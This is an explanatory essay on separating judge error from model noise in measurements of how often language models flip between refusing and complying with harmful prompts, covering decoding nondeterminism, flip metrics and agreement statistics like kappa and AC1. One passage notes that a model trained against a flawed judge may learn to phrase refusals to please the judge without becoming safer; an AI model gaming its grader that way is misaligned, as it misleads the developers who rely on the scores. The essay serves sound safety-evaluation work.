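# Separating Judge Noise from Model Noise in Measurements of Refusal Variability

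## What is refusal variability, and how is it measured?

Refusal variability is the tendency of a language model to refuse a request on one try and comply with the same request on another. Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as help with a crime, and evaluators check the training by sending the model a list of harmful prompts and counting the refusals. They usually send each prompt once, but one answer may not be a good guide to the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran 876 harmful prompts twenty times each on four small open models. Between 18 and 28 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model, received more than one kind of verdict.

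Those runs produced 70,080 responses, far too many for a person to read, so other language models read them. A percentage like Larsen's is produced in three steps. The model turns a prompt into a response, meaning one complete text. A judge, which may be a language model, a trained classifier, a keyword rule or a person, reads the response and gives a verdict on it, such as refusal or compliance. An analyst then summarizes many verdicts as one number. A flip is a difference between verdicts on the same prompt, and it is often hard to tell whether that difference comes from the model.

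### How one prompt gives different responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters into the pick. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

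p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the first word of a reply can be only one of two tokens: "I", as in "I can't help with that", with a score of 2, or "Here", as in "Here are the steps", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, "I" has a probability of 73 per cent and "Here" 27 per cent. Lowering the temperature makes the higher-scoring token more likely, so "I" rises to 88 per cent at 0.5 and 97 per cent at 0.3. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software instead skips the random draw and always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

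The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. In principle, the same prompt, temperature and seed give the same text, and a new seed gives a new set of draws. Because each token depends on the ones before it, one different draw can change the rest of the response. For example, a reply that opens with "I" will probably become a refusal, while one that opens with "Here" probably won't.

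Evaluators do not always control these settings. In early 2025, Anthropic's API reference listed a default temperature of 1.0, which developers could lower to zero. Some newer models accept only the default. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any other value, according to documentation from LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many companies' models.

Even where greedy decoding is available, there are reasons not to rely on it. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that greedy decoding is the most common setup in tests of resistance to misuse, while chatbots in ordinary use sample their answers. A greedy test follows only one path through the model's probabilities, so it misses harmful answers that users would sometimes see. The paper favors sampling several responses under realistic settings and judging each one independently.

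### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

Greedy decoding looks as if it should remove the variation altogether. It doesn't, and the reason lies in how computers add.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains this using decimal numbers with three significant digits, and 1230 + 4 + 4 is a similar example. Working from the left, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

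A language model adds up very long lists of numbers for every token. The order of addition depends on how the graphics chip divides the work, which depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together for speed. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the same request may share a batch with different requests on different runs. When the batch size changes, the chip groups the additions differently, and the scores change very slightly.

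Accounts differ on how much of this is due to batching. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changing order of operations to parallel threads on the chip and their scheduling. Thinking Machines rejects the popular version of this explanation, in which the result depends on which thread finishes first. Repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data gives results that match to the last bit, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same outputs. Outputs vary because the set of requests changes, and no user controls who else is online. The batching account seems better for ordinary text generation, and the experiments by Yuan and colleagues fit it well enough, since they vary the batch size and hardware between runs. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks,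 have a further source of variation, because the choice of sub-network can depend on the other requests in the batch (*DiFR*, 2025).

Rounding differences usually don't change which token ranks first, but they can when the top two are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues report a case where "have" had a probability of 46.65 per cent and "know" had 46.64. A rounding difference is enough to swap those two, and the texts diverge from there. If the near-tie is between the opening of a refusal and the opening of an answer, the swap can change whether the model refuses, while elsewhere it may change only the phrasing.

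Engineers can fix the order of addition with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) uses them to test refusal flips. The guarantee covers one model on one software stack and one type of chip, and an evaluator who reaches a model over the internet generally can't count on it. Microsoft offers a seed setting on its hosted service as a best effort, but warns that identical calls may still return different text.

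All of this also applies to a judge that is a language model. Its verdicts can depend on its temperature, its seed, and the other requests in its batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists automated judging among the practices that rely on the false assumption that greedy decoding is repeatable.

### Refusal, partial compliance and compliance

Counting flips requires first defining the categories the judge uses to sort responses. Larsen uses three categories. A refusal declines to answer or redirects the user towards safety. Partial compliance gives limited information with caveats or warnings. Compliance answers the harmful request directly.

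Refusal and compliance are fairly clear categories, but competent readers disagree about partial compliance, partly because it borders on both and partly because its definition combines how much help the response gives with how cautious it sounds. For example, when a user asks for the full lyrics of a copyrighted song, the model might quote two lines, summarise the rest and explain that it can't reproduce the whole text. One judge will call that a refusal because the user did not get the song, while another will call it partial compliance because two lines did appear. A response that opens with a stern warning and then gives a complete, usable answer to a harmful question is also hard to label, since the warning suggests partial compliance and the content suggests compliance. Incoherent text, which high temperatures sometimes produce, doesn't clearly fit any category.

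A judge's instructions may leave it to decide where refusal ends and compliance begins. The judge prompt that Larsen prints asks for exactly one of three words, REFUSE, PARTIAL or COMPLY, but does not define them. A short program then records whichever of those words appears first in the judge's reply, so "I would not call this COMPLY; it is a REFUSE" would be recorded as compliance.

Many benchmarks use only two labels, so the evaluator has to classify borderline responses as either refusal or compliance. The model looks better if partial compliance counts as refusal than if it counts as compliance, and the choice also changes how variable the model looks.

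### Three ways to summarise the verdicts

Take an invented prompt. A model answers it 20 times, and the judge returns 16 refusals, 3 partial compliances and 1 compliance.

The any-flip rate is the share of prompts with at least one differing verdict among their k responses. Each prompt either counts or doesn't, and this one counts. If 25 out of 100 prompts had at least one differing verdict, the any-flip rate would be 25 per cent. Larsen's 18 to 28 per cent is a rate of this kind.

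Pairwise disagreement, B for short, is the chance that verdicts on two different responses to the same prompt differ. Twenty verdicts make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. A refusal pairs with a partial compliance in 16 × 3 = 48 of them, a refusal with the compliance in 16, and a partial compliance with the compliance in 3. That makes 67 differing pairs, so B = 67/190, or about 0.35. In general, if n_c is the number of verdicts in category c,

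B = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (k(k − 1))

Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) is the share of a prompt's verdicts that fall in its most common category. A score of 1 means that every verdict was the same. Larsen calls a prompt unstable when its SSI is below 0.8, but acknowledges that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The invented prompt has an SSI of 16/20 = 0.80, so it just counts as stable. If the judge had read one of the 16 refusals as partial compliance, the SSI would have been 0.75 and the prompt would have counted as unstable, even though the model's responses were the same.

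The treatment of the middle category moves the numbers as well:

| Partial compliance counts as | Verdicts | Any flip? | Pairwise disagreement | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its own category | 16, 3, 1 | yes | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| refusal | 19, 1 | yes | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| compliance | 16, 4 | yes | 0.34 | 0.80 |

The any-flip answer is "yes" in every row because it treats one differing verdict in twenty the same as an even split. The chance of a "yes" also rises with the number of responses. Suppose each verdict on a prompt independently has a 95 per cent chance of being a refusal and a 5 per cent chance of being a compliance. The chance of at least one flip is then 9.5 per cent with two responses, 23 per cent with five and 64 per cent with twenty, even though the model and the judge are unchanged. The expected value of B is 9.5 per cent in all three cases, so B is safer for comparing studies that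 drew different numbers of responses. The SSI has a milder version of the same problem, since it equals 1 by construction with one response and tends to fall as more are added.

None of these measures shows whether the model mostly refused or mostly complied. Sixteen refusals and four compliances get the same scores as the reverse, though the difference matters to anyone responsible for the model. The scores also depend on which runs are pooled. Larsen's main SSI combines four temperatures with five seeds at each, so it mixes the effect of changing the temperature with the effect of rerunning the prompt at the same temperature.

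### What can cause a flip

Suppose the record for a prompt reads refusal, refusal, compliance. There are three ways this could have come about.

The model may have changed its behaviour, declining twice and then answering. This is model noise, which most people think of when they hear that a model is inconsistent.

Another possibility is random judge error, where the judge reads the same refusal twice and labels it "refusal" the first time and "compliance" the second. Sampling the judge's verdicts at a temperature above zero is an obvious possible cause.

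The verdict may also have flipped because the wording changed, although the behaviour was the same. In that case, the model refused all three times, twice with "I can't help with that" and once with "Let's talk about what is going on instead". A keyword rule that looks for "I can't" will miss the second wording every time. Language-model judges can have similar blind spots that are harder to find. This systematic judge error is easy to overlook because the judge gives the same verdicts when run again on the same responses, which makes it appear reliable. The flip occurs only when the judge has such a blind spot and the model varies its wording.

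Judge noise includes both kinds of judge error. It can also hide a real flip when the judge mistakes the only compliant answer for another refusal.

### Why the cause matters

The right response to frequent flips depends on their source. If the model is the source, drawing more samples gives a better estimate of how often it complies. If the judge gives different verdicts on identical text, it may be more efficient to have it read the same responses several times and take the majority verdict. If the judge misclassifies a particular kind of wording, neither more samples nor repeated judging helps. A thousand more responses would give a precise estimate of the wrong rate, and each would be another chance for the judge to report compliance that never happened.

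The stakes are higher when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. A model that answers a dangerous question one time in twenty is a problem because a user can ask twenty times. But if the model refused every time and the judge misread one refusal, those results give the developer no reason to hold it back. It is worse to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real compliance as a grading error, which is easy to do once a team knows that its judge is noisy.

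Confusing model noise with judge noise also leads to the wrong fix. Developers can address model noise with more safety training, or perhaps a lower sampling temperature in deployment, but judge noise requires clearer category definitions, a different judge or human review. A developer who makes this mistake and trains the model using a judge that consistently misclassifies some responses may teach it to phrase refusals in ways the judge scores well without making it safer.

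## How can judge errors make a steady model look inconsistent?

If a model refuses a prompt every time, it has no model noise on that prompt, so any flip in the recorded verdicts must come from the judge. Suppose the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability e, and that its errors are independent.

Over k responses there are only two ways to get a record without a flip. Either the judge reads all k responses correctly, with probability (1 − e)^k, or it gets all k of them wrong, with probability e^k, which produces an unbroken run of false compliances. Any other record contains at least one differing verdict. For this model, then,

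any-flip rate = 1 − (1 − e)^k − e^k

In practice, the result depends almost entirely on (1 − e)^k, which shrinks with every extra response. With an error rate of 2 per cent and five responses, the last term is only about three in a billion.

| Judge's error rate | 2 responses | 5 responses | 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 33.2% |

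A judge that is right 98 per cent of the time will make a third of prompts look unstable at twenty responses per prompt, even if the model always refuses. Repeated medical screening has the same problem. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, the chance of a false positive at any one mammogram was between 1.4 and 4.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one over ten visits was 18.2 per cent.

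These figures are close to published flip rates. An independent judge error of 1.0 to 1.6 per cent would reproduce Larsen's range of 18 to 28 per cent from a perfectly steady model. This doesn't show that judge error produced Larsen's figures, but the any-flip rate alone can't rule it out.

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests that fail a model on a prompt if the judge flags any one of its responses as harmful. For a model that always refuses, the false failure rate is 1 − (1 − e)^k, nearly the same as the any-flip rate. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, criticise this rule because false alarms accumulate as responses are added. They recommend collecting several flagged responses to a request before concluding that the model complied.

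### Comparing studies with different numbers of responses

Pairwise disagreement, whose expected value doesn't depend on k, has a simple form here. Two verdicts on the steady model differ if the judge errs on the first response and not the second, or on the second and not the first. Each of these has probability e(1 − e), so

B = 2e(1 − e)

A judge with a 1 per cent error rate gives an expected B of 2.0 per cent. (That is also the two-response column of the table, since two responses make exactly one pair.)

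A judge that errs on 2 per cent of responses can make a perfectly steady model appear to flip on 10 per cent of prompts when a team draws five responses per prompt, and on 33 per cent when it draws twenty. Two teams that draw different numbers of responses could therefore report that one model is more than three times as unstable as another, even though both are steady and the judge error is the same. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gives the same warning about rerunning judges that compare the quality of two answers.

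In Larsen's results for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 12.6 per cent of prompts flipped across five responses at temperature 1.0, its least stable setting, and 18.4 per cent flipped across all twenty responses. Comparing the 18.4 per cent with another lab's five-response figure would unfairly make Gemma look less consistent. A team with twenty responses can get a comparable any-flip rate by averaging the rate over random groups of five.

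### When the model varies too

A single error rate is enough for a model that always refuses, because the judge can only mistake a refusal for a compliance. If the model sometimes complies, the judge can also mistake a compliance for a refusal, and the two error rates may differ. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Haiku credited 10.4 per cent of the points that answers lacked but missed only 0.1 per cent of the points they contained, so its overall error rate of 4.7 per cent describes neither mistake well.

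The calculation therefore needs two numbers. Sensitivity, s, is the chance that the judge reports a refusal when there is one. The false-refusal rate, f, is the chance that it reports a refusal when there isn't one, counting partial compliance as not refusing. If the model refuses a prompt with probability p, a reported refusal is either a real one that the judge recognised, with probability sp, or a compliance that it misread, with probability f(1 − p). Adding these gives the reported refusal rate, r:

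r = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

This equation comes from work on imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) apply it to language-model judges. Solving the equation for p gives a correction, given estimates of s and f.

For example, a judge might have a sensitivity of s = 0.98 and a false-refusal rate of f = 0.35. That false-refusal rate is very high but plausible. In Larsen's study, two judges labelled the same 35,005 responses. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's labels are treated as correct, Llama 3.1 70B has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a false-refusal rate of 0.37. If Llama's labels are treated as correct, Haiku has a sensitivity of 0.92 and a false-refusal rate of 0.04. Neither set of labels is human, so these figures are a rough guide to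 what is plausible, not measurements of either judge.

If the judge's errors are independent, reported pairwise disagreement is 2r(1 − r), while the model's true disagreement is 2p(1 − p):

| True refusal rate | Reported refusal rate | True disagreement | Reported disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
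| 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.46 |

The judge's errors add flips to the prompt that the model always refuses. On the 50/50 prompt they hide some flips, because the judge misreads some compliances as refusals and makes the responses look more uniform than they are. The bottom row shows the most extreme case. A model that complies every time is perfectly consistent, though unsafe, but it looks almost as erratic as a coin toss.

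Disagreement peaks when refusals and compliances are equally common, so judge error inflates it when the reported refusal rate is closer to one half than the true rate is, and masks it when the reported rate is further away. With these values of s and f, judge error masks disagreement for true refusal rates between about 0.40 and 0.95 and inflates it outside that range, though different error rates move the boundaries. Lee and colleagues show a related effect on averages. A judge that accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75 per cent and understates it above that.

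In the second row of the table, the reported numbers are almost exactly right, but only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Suppose 1,900 of 2,000 responses are refusals and 100 are compliances. The judge mislabels about 38 of the refusals and 35 of the compliances, so it reports 103 compliances. An auditor who checked only the total would miss that more than a third of the reported compliances are refusals and that 35 real compliances were left out.

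Whether judge error inflates or masks variability across a whole benchmark depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model always refuses 90 of 100 prompts and refuses the other 10 half the time. The true any-flip rate over twenty responses is 10 per cent. With the same judge, the reported rate is about 40 per cent, because a third of the 90 steady prompts show a flip as well as the 10 unsteady ones. Average pairwise disagreement rises less, from 0.05 to 0.08. It rises even though each unsteady prompt looks slightly steadier than it is, because there are nine times as many steady prompts. Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so tests of those requests mostly have a similar mix, and I expect independent judge error to inflate flip rates more often than it hides flips.

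### Errors that repeat

All of these figures depend on the judge's errors being independent. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, make the same assumption about repeated answers to one prompt, and their predictions matched the results of 10,000 simulated runs. However, their judge was a program that flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the match confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that real judges' errors are independent. The paper's safeguard is to send each response to the judge in a fresh conversation. That stops one verdict from influencing the next, but the judge can still make the same mistake on similar texts.

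Suppose a model is given 100 prompts twenty times each and refuses every time. The judge gets 20 of the 2,000 verdicts wrong, an average error rate of 1 per cent. The number of flips depends on where those 20 errors fall.

Judge error may be random, meaning that each call has an independent chance of error. The any-flip formula then applies directly, and about 18 of the 100 prompts flip. If the judge reads the same 2,000 responses again, it will make mistakes on different responses, and a different set of prompts will flip.

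The response's wording may instead determine the error. Suppose the judge always misreads one unusual way of refusing, and the model uses it with 1 per cent probability on every prompt. Again, about 18 prompts flip, because each response is a new draw of the wording. Rerunning the judge doesn't expose this error because it is systematic.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, show how strongly wording can affect safety judges. They asked 11 language models which of two texts was safer. The texts were identical except for an apology at the start of one, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R favoured the other version by 49. Yet most of the 11 judges changed almost none of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the test. Choosing the safer text is a different task from labelling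 a refusal, and the effect was much smaller when the texts came from different models. Still, a judge with this weakness could easily give different verdicts on two equally harmful answers if only one of them opens with "I'm sorry".

Judge errors that depend on a response's wording can also make model noise look larger than it is. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, Larsen's five-response flip rate rose from 5.1 per cent at temperature zero to 23.6 per cent at 1.0. Random judge errors that are equally likely on every call can't explain this rise, because they would add about as many flips at one temperature as at another. But a higher temperature also makes the wording more varied, which gives a judge that misreads certain wordings more chances to make mistakes. Part of the rise could therefore be judge noise.

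Finally, the error may be fixed for the whole prompt. For example, the judge might misunderstand one request and label every response to it as compliance. All 20 errors then fall on that prompt, so there are no flips and pairwise disagreement is zero. The reported refusal rate is still 99 per cent instead of 100, as it was when the errors produced 18 flips. If the model really does switch between refusing and complying on a prompt, a judge that labels every response a refusal would hide the flips.

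Schwinn and colleagues found signs of errors like these when they compared four safety judges with human labels. Accuracy differed considerably between harmful requests, and on several requests the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong. The researchers had people label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, so their sample contains an unusual number of hard cases. The finding also limits their advice to collect several flagged responses, which helps when false alarms are independent but adds no evidence if the judge misclassifies every response to a request.

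### Errors that gather on a few prompts

Most real judge errors probably fall between being spread evenly across prompts and being concentrated on one. A judge may be nearly perfect on blunt refusals of bomb-making requests but unreliable on partial answers about copyrighted lyrics. If the average error rate stays at 1 per cent but all the errors fall on 5 per cent of the prompts, the judge errs 20 per cent of the time on those prompts. Over twenty responses per prompt, almost all of them flip and the other prompts never do. The any-flip rate is therefore 4.9 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent when the same average error is spread evenly.

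Judge errors make more prompts look flipped when they are spread across many prompts than when they are concentrated on a few, because each prompt can count as flipped only once. Most spread-out errors fall on prompts with no flip yet, and each of these adds a prompt to the count, whereas further errors on a prompt that has already flipped don't change it.

The mathematical reason is that 1 − (1 − e)^k − e^k is a concave function of e, meaning that its graph bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is never higher than the function's value at the average. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for the same formula in a different setting, where a model attempts a task several times and learns only if the scores differ. The paper also derives the equivalent result for p(1 − p), which for judge errors becomes

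average B = 2ē(1 − ē) − 2Var(e)

Here ē is the average of the judge's error rate across prompts, and Var(e) is the variance of that rate. In the example, concentrating the errors in fewer prompts cuts B by a fifth, from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent, and cuts the any-flip rate by almost three quarters.

Ayyagari's data show the effect in a real judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 quality comparisons ten times each, and two runs disagreed on an average of 4.9 per cent of them. If the judge had been equally likely to change its verdict on every comparison, that rate of disagreement would have produced at least one change on about 23 per cent of them, but only 12.5 per cent had any. Two runs disagreed about 40 per cent of the time on those comparisons.

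Zhu's checklist errors were also concentrated, with 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85 mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. That result suggests that some items are hard for almost any judge, but it is only indirect evidence about one judge reading many responses to the same prompt, because it comes from different judges reading the same item.

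Refusal flips also cluster on particular prompts. Gemma's five-response flip rates at Larsen's four temperatures were 4.9, 9.9, 11.3 and 12.6 per cent. If the flips at each temperature had fallen on prompts at random, about 34 per cent of prompts would have flipped at least once. Only 18.4 per cent flipped anywhere in the twenty responses, so many prompts must have flipped at more than one temperature. The flips include both model noise and judge noise, which this calculation can't separate.

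If an evaluator knows only a judge's average error rate, the any-flip formula therefore gives an upper limit on the flips the judge could create on steady prompts, as long as its errors on any one prompt are independent. Using the formula in reverse, to estimate the error rate from observed flips, is riskier because the estimate can be too low. In the example with gathered errors, an evaluator who saw 4.9 per cent of steady prompts flip and assumed the errors were evenly spread would estimate the judge's error rate at 0.25 per cent, a quarter of its true value.

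## Why can judges agree 99 per cent of the time and still be unreliable?

An evaluator who doesn't know a judge's error rates can have a second judge label the same responses and count how often the two verdicts match. This takes little effort because nobody has to work out the right answers, but unreliable judges can also agree often. When a model refuses almost everything, two judges will agree on almost every response, even if neither can recognise a compliance.

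Suppose two judges label responses without reading them, each choosing "refusal" at random 95 per cent of the time and "compliance" the rest. Out of 10,000 responses, both judges will label about 9,025 "refusal", since 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and about 25 "compliance", so they will agree about 90.5 per cent of the time.

When two judges label almost every response a refusal, they must agree on most responses, however poorly they identify compliance. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that two raters who each give a positive rating 90 per cent of the time must agree on at least 80 per cent of cases, because their negative ratings together cover at most 20 per cent. Likewise, two judges that each report 95 per cent refusals must agree at least 90 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent refusals the minimum is 99 per cent, and the judges can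 agree that often without ever identifying the same response as compliant.

### Agreement by category

The 35,005 pairs of verdicts from Larsen's two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, cover responses from two of the study's models. Haiku's verdicts are in the rows here and Llama's in the columns:

| | Llama: refusal | Llama: partial | Llama: compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: refusal | 27,933 | 197 | 6 | 28,136 |
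| Haiku: partial | 1,580 | 1,842 | 532 | 3,954 |
| Haiku: compliance | 940 | 558 | 1,417 | 2,915 |
| Total | 30,453 | 2,597 | 1,955 | 35,005 |

Percent agreement, P_o, is the share of responses on the diagonal, where the two verdicts match. Here it is 31,192 / 35,005, or 89.1 per cent.

Category-specific agreement is the same idea applied to one category at a time. If n_cc is the number of responses that both judges put in category c, and a_c and b_c are the totals that each judge put there, then

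specific agreement = 2n_cc / (a_c + b_c)

For refusals this is 2 × 27,933 / (30,453 + 28,136) = 0.95. For partial compliance it is 0.56, and for compliance 0.58. The judges agree very well about refusals, which fill most of the table, but rather badly about the other two categories. Both models mostly refuse, so a prompt usually counts as flipped because at least one of its responses was judged partial compliance or compliance, the verdicts the other judge is most likely to dispute.

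The 0.58 for compliance combines two different figures. Llama's labels matched only 49 per cent of the compliances that Haiku recorded, while Haiku's matched 72 per cent of Llama's. Haiku also labelled 940 responses as compliance that Llama labelled as refusals, and the reverse happened six times. Some of the disagreement is over whether compliance was partial or full. Merging those two categories into "not a refusal" raises specific agreement to 0.76, which is still well below the figure for refusals.

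Specific agreement does not correct for chance agreement. The two judges that never read anything would score 0.95 on refusals and 0.05 on compliances. The measure is easy to interpret here because the low score is for compliances, the category where it matters that the judges read nothing.

### Correcting for chance

Most agreement coefficients try to subtract the luck. They have the form

(P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

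where P_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, warn that the word "chance" can mislead, because nobody observes P_e. It comes from an assumption about how the judges would have behaved if they had nothing to go on, and the coefficients differ mainly in that assumption.

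Cohen's kappa assumes that each judge keeps its own overall rates and assigns labels independently of the other judge:

P_e = Σ_c a_c b_c / n²

With n = 35,005, Larsen's table gives an expected agreement of 0.712. Kappa is therefore (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62, as Larsen reports. Larsen describes this as "substantial", a label from Landis and Koch's scale, which runs from "poor" to "almost perfect". The "substantial" band starts at 0.61, so the result is just above its lower limit. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary.

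Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements and can handle any number of judges:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the chance that two verdicts on the same response differ, averaged over responses. D_e is the chance that two verdicts differ when drawn at random from the pool of verdicts on all responses. Both are versions of pairwise disagreement, B, but the verdicts come from different judges, or from one judge reading different versions of a text. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), alpha is zero when judges can't tell the items apart or when they assign labels drawn at random from the pool.

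### The kappa paradox

Both coefficients can be low despite high agreement when one category dominates. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in 1990 in *High agreement but low kappa*. Suppose two judges agree on 90 per cent of responses and report refusals equally often. If each reports 50 per cent refusals, kappa is 0.80. If each reports 95 per cent, kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance. This prevalence effect occurs because chance agreement is so high on skewed data that a few disagreements can bring observed agreement down to the chance level or below.

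A second effect, the bias effect, arises when the judges report refusals at different rates. Suppose two judges agree that 60 of 100 responses are refusals and 10 are compliances, but disagree on the other 30. If each judge calls 15 of those 30 refusals, kappa is 0.20. If one judge calls all 30 refusals, kappa rises to 0.29. The difference in the judges' overall rates lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the same 70 matches produce a higher kappa, even though one judge is now consistently stricter than the other.

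For two categories, both effects fit into one formula. Let u be the share of responses that both judges call refusals minus the share that both call compliances, and let v be the difference between the judges' refusal rates. Then

κ = (2P_o − 1 − u² + v²) / (1 − u² + v²)

Lopsided data make u large, which lowers kappa, while a difference in strictness between the judges makes v large, which raises it. In refusal data, u matters far more. Larsen's disagreements are very one-sided, with Llama choosing "refusal" in 2,520 of the 2,723 cases where only one judge did. With the two compliance categories merged, this imbalance raises kappa only slightly, to 0.717 from the 0.715 that an even split of the disagreements would have given.

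One remedy is to set u and v to zero, which fixes chance agreement at one half and reduces kappa to 2P_o − 1. This is known as PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa. PABAK ignores the base rate, so it carries the same information as percent agreement on a different scale. The judges that never read the responses get a PABAK of 0.81.

The other popular remedy is AC1, which Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives from a different picture of guessing. Kappa's chance term treats every verdict as a potential guess. In Gwet's model a judge classifies most items with certainty, and correctly, and tosses a fair coin for the rest. Two judges can agree by luck only if at least one of them tossed a coin, and then they match half the time. Nobody can see which verdicts were tosses, so Gwet estimates how common they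 are from how evenly the verdicts spread over the two categories. If π is the average share of refusals, the estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly all verdicts are the same. Half of that is the chance term:

P_e = 2π(1 − π)

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the general formula for q categories, P_e = Σ_c π_c(1 − π_c) / (q − 1). In Larsen's table, P_e is 0.143, a fifth of kappa's 0.712, so AC1 is (0.891 − 0.143) / (1 − 0.143) = 0.87.

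The next table keeps agreement at 90 per cent, with both judges reporting the same share of refusals, and changes only that share.

| Refusals reported by each judge | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Specific agreement on compliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 95% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 |

### The dispute over AC1

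Gwet objects that kappa can fall because of the mix of responses being judged, even when the judges are just as accurate. Suppose two judges are each right about 95 per cent of the time on both refusals and compliances, with independent errors. They agree on 90.5 per cent of responses whatever the mix. But kappa is 0.81 if half the responses are refusals, 0.45 if 95 per cent are, and exactly 0 if all of them are. AC1 stays between 0.81 and 0.90 throughout. An evaluator comparing judges across benchmarks with different refusal rates would understandably prefer AC1 because it varies less.

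There is also evidence for this stability from patient data and simulations. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) tested both coefficients on interviewers' diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients. Gwet was a co-author, and AC1 became much more popular after the study came out. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

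Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 is stable because it measures something else. If two raters label independently and each gives a positive rating with probability π, they disagree with probability 2π(1 − π). AC1 compares observed agreement with this expected disagreement, whereas kappa compares it with expected agreement. Expected disagreement shrinks as the data become more skewed, so AC1 rises just when agreement gets easier. The judges that never read the responses get an AC1 of 0.895. In Vach and Gerke's more extreme example, two raters each give 90 per cent positive ratings and agree on 80 per cent of cases, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Their kappa is −0.11, but their AC1 is 0.76.

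Readers should therefore not interpret AC1 on kappa's scale. If Larsen had reported AC1 instead of kappa, agreement on the same 35,005 pairs of verdicts would have moved from "substantial" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch bands. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review of methods for radiologists, says AC1 is less sensitive to prevalence but also says that those labels don't apply to it.

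Both sides' examples can produce the same data. If the two judges that are right 95 per cent of the time assess a model that always refuses, each will report 95 per cent refusals, with the mistakes scattered at random. Their verdicts will look exactly like those of the two judges that never read the responses. Both pairs get a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.895. Gwet can fairly object that kappa is too low for the competent judges, and Vach and Gerke can fairly object that AC1 is too high for the useless ones. The verdicts can't distinguish the two pairs because the sample contains no compliances, which the competent judges would treat differently from refusals.

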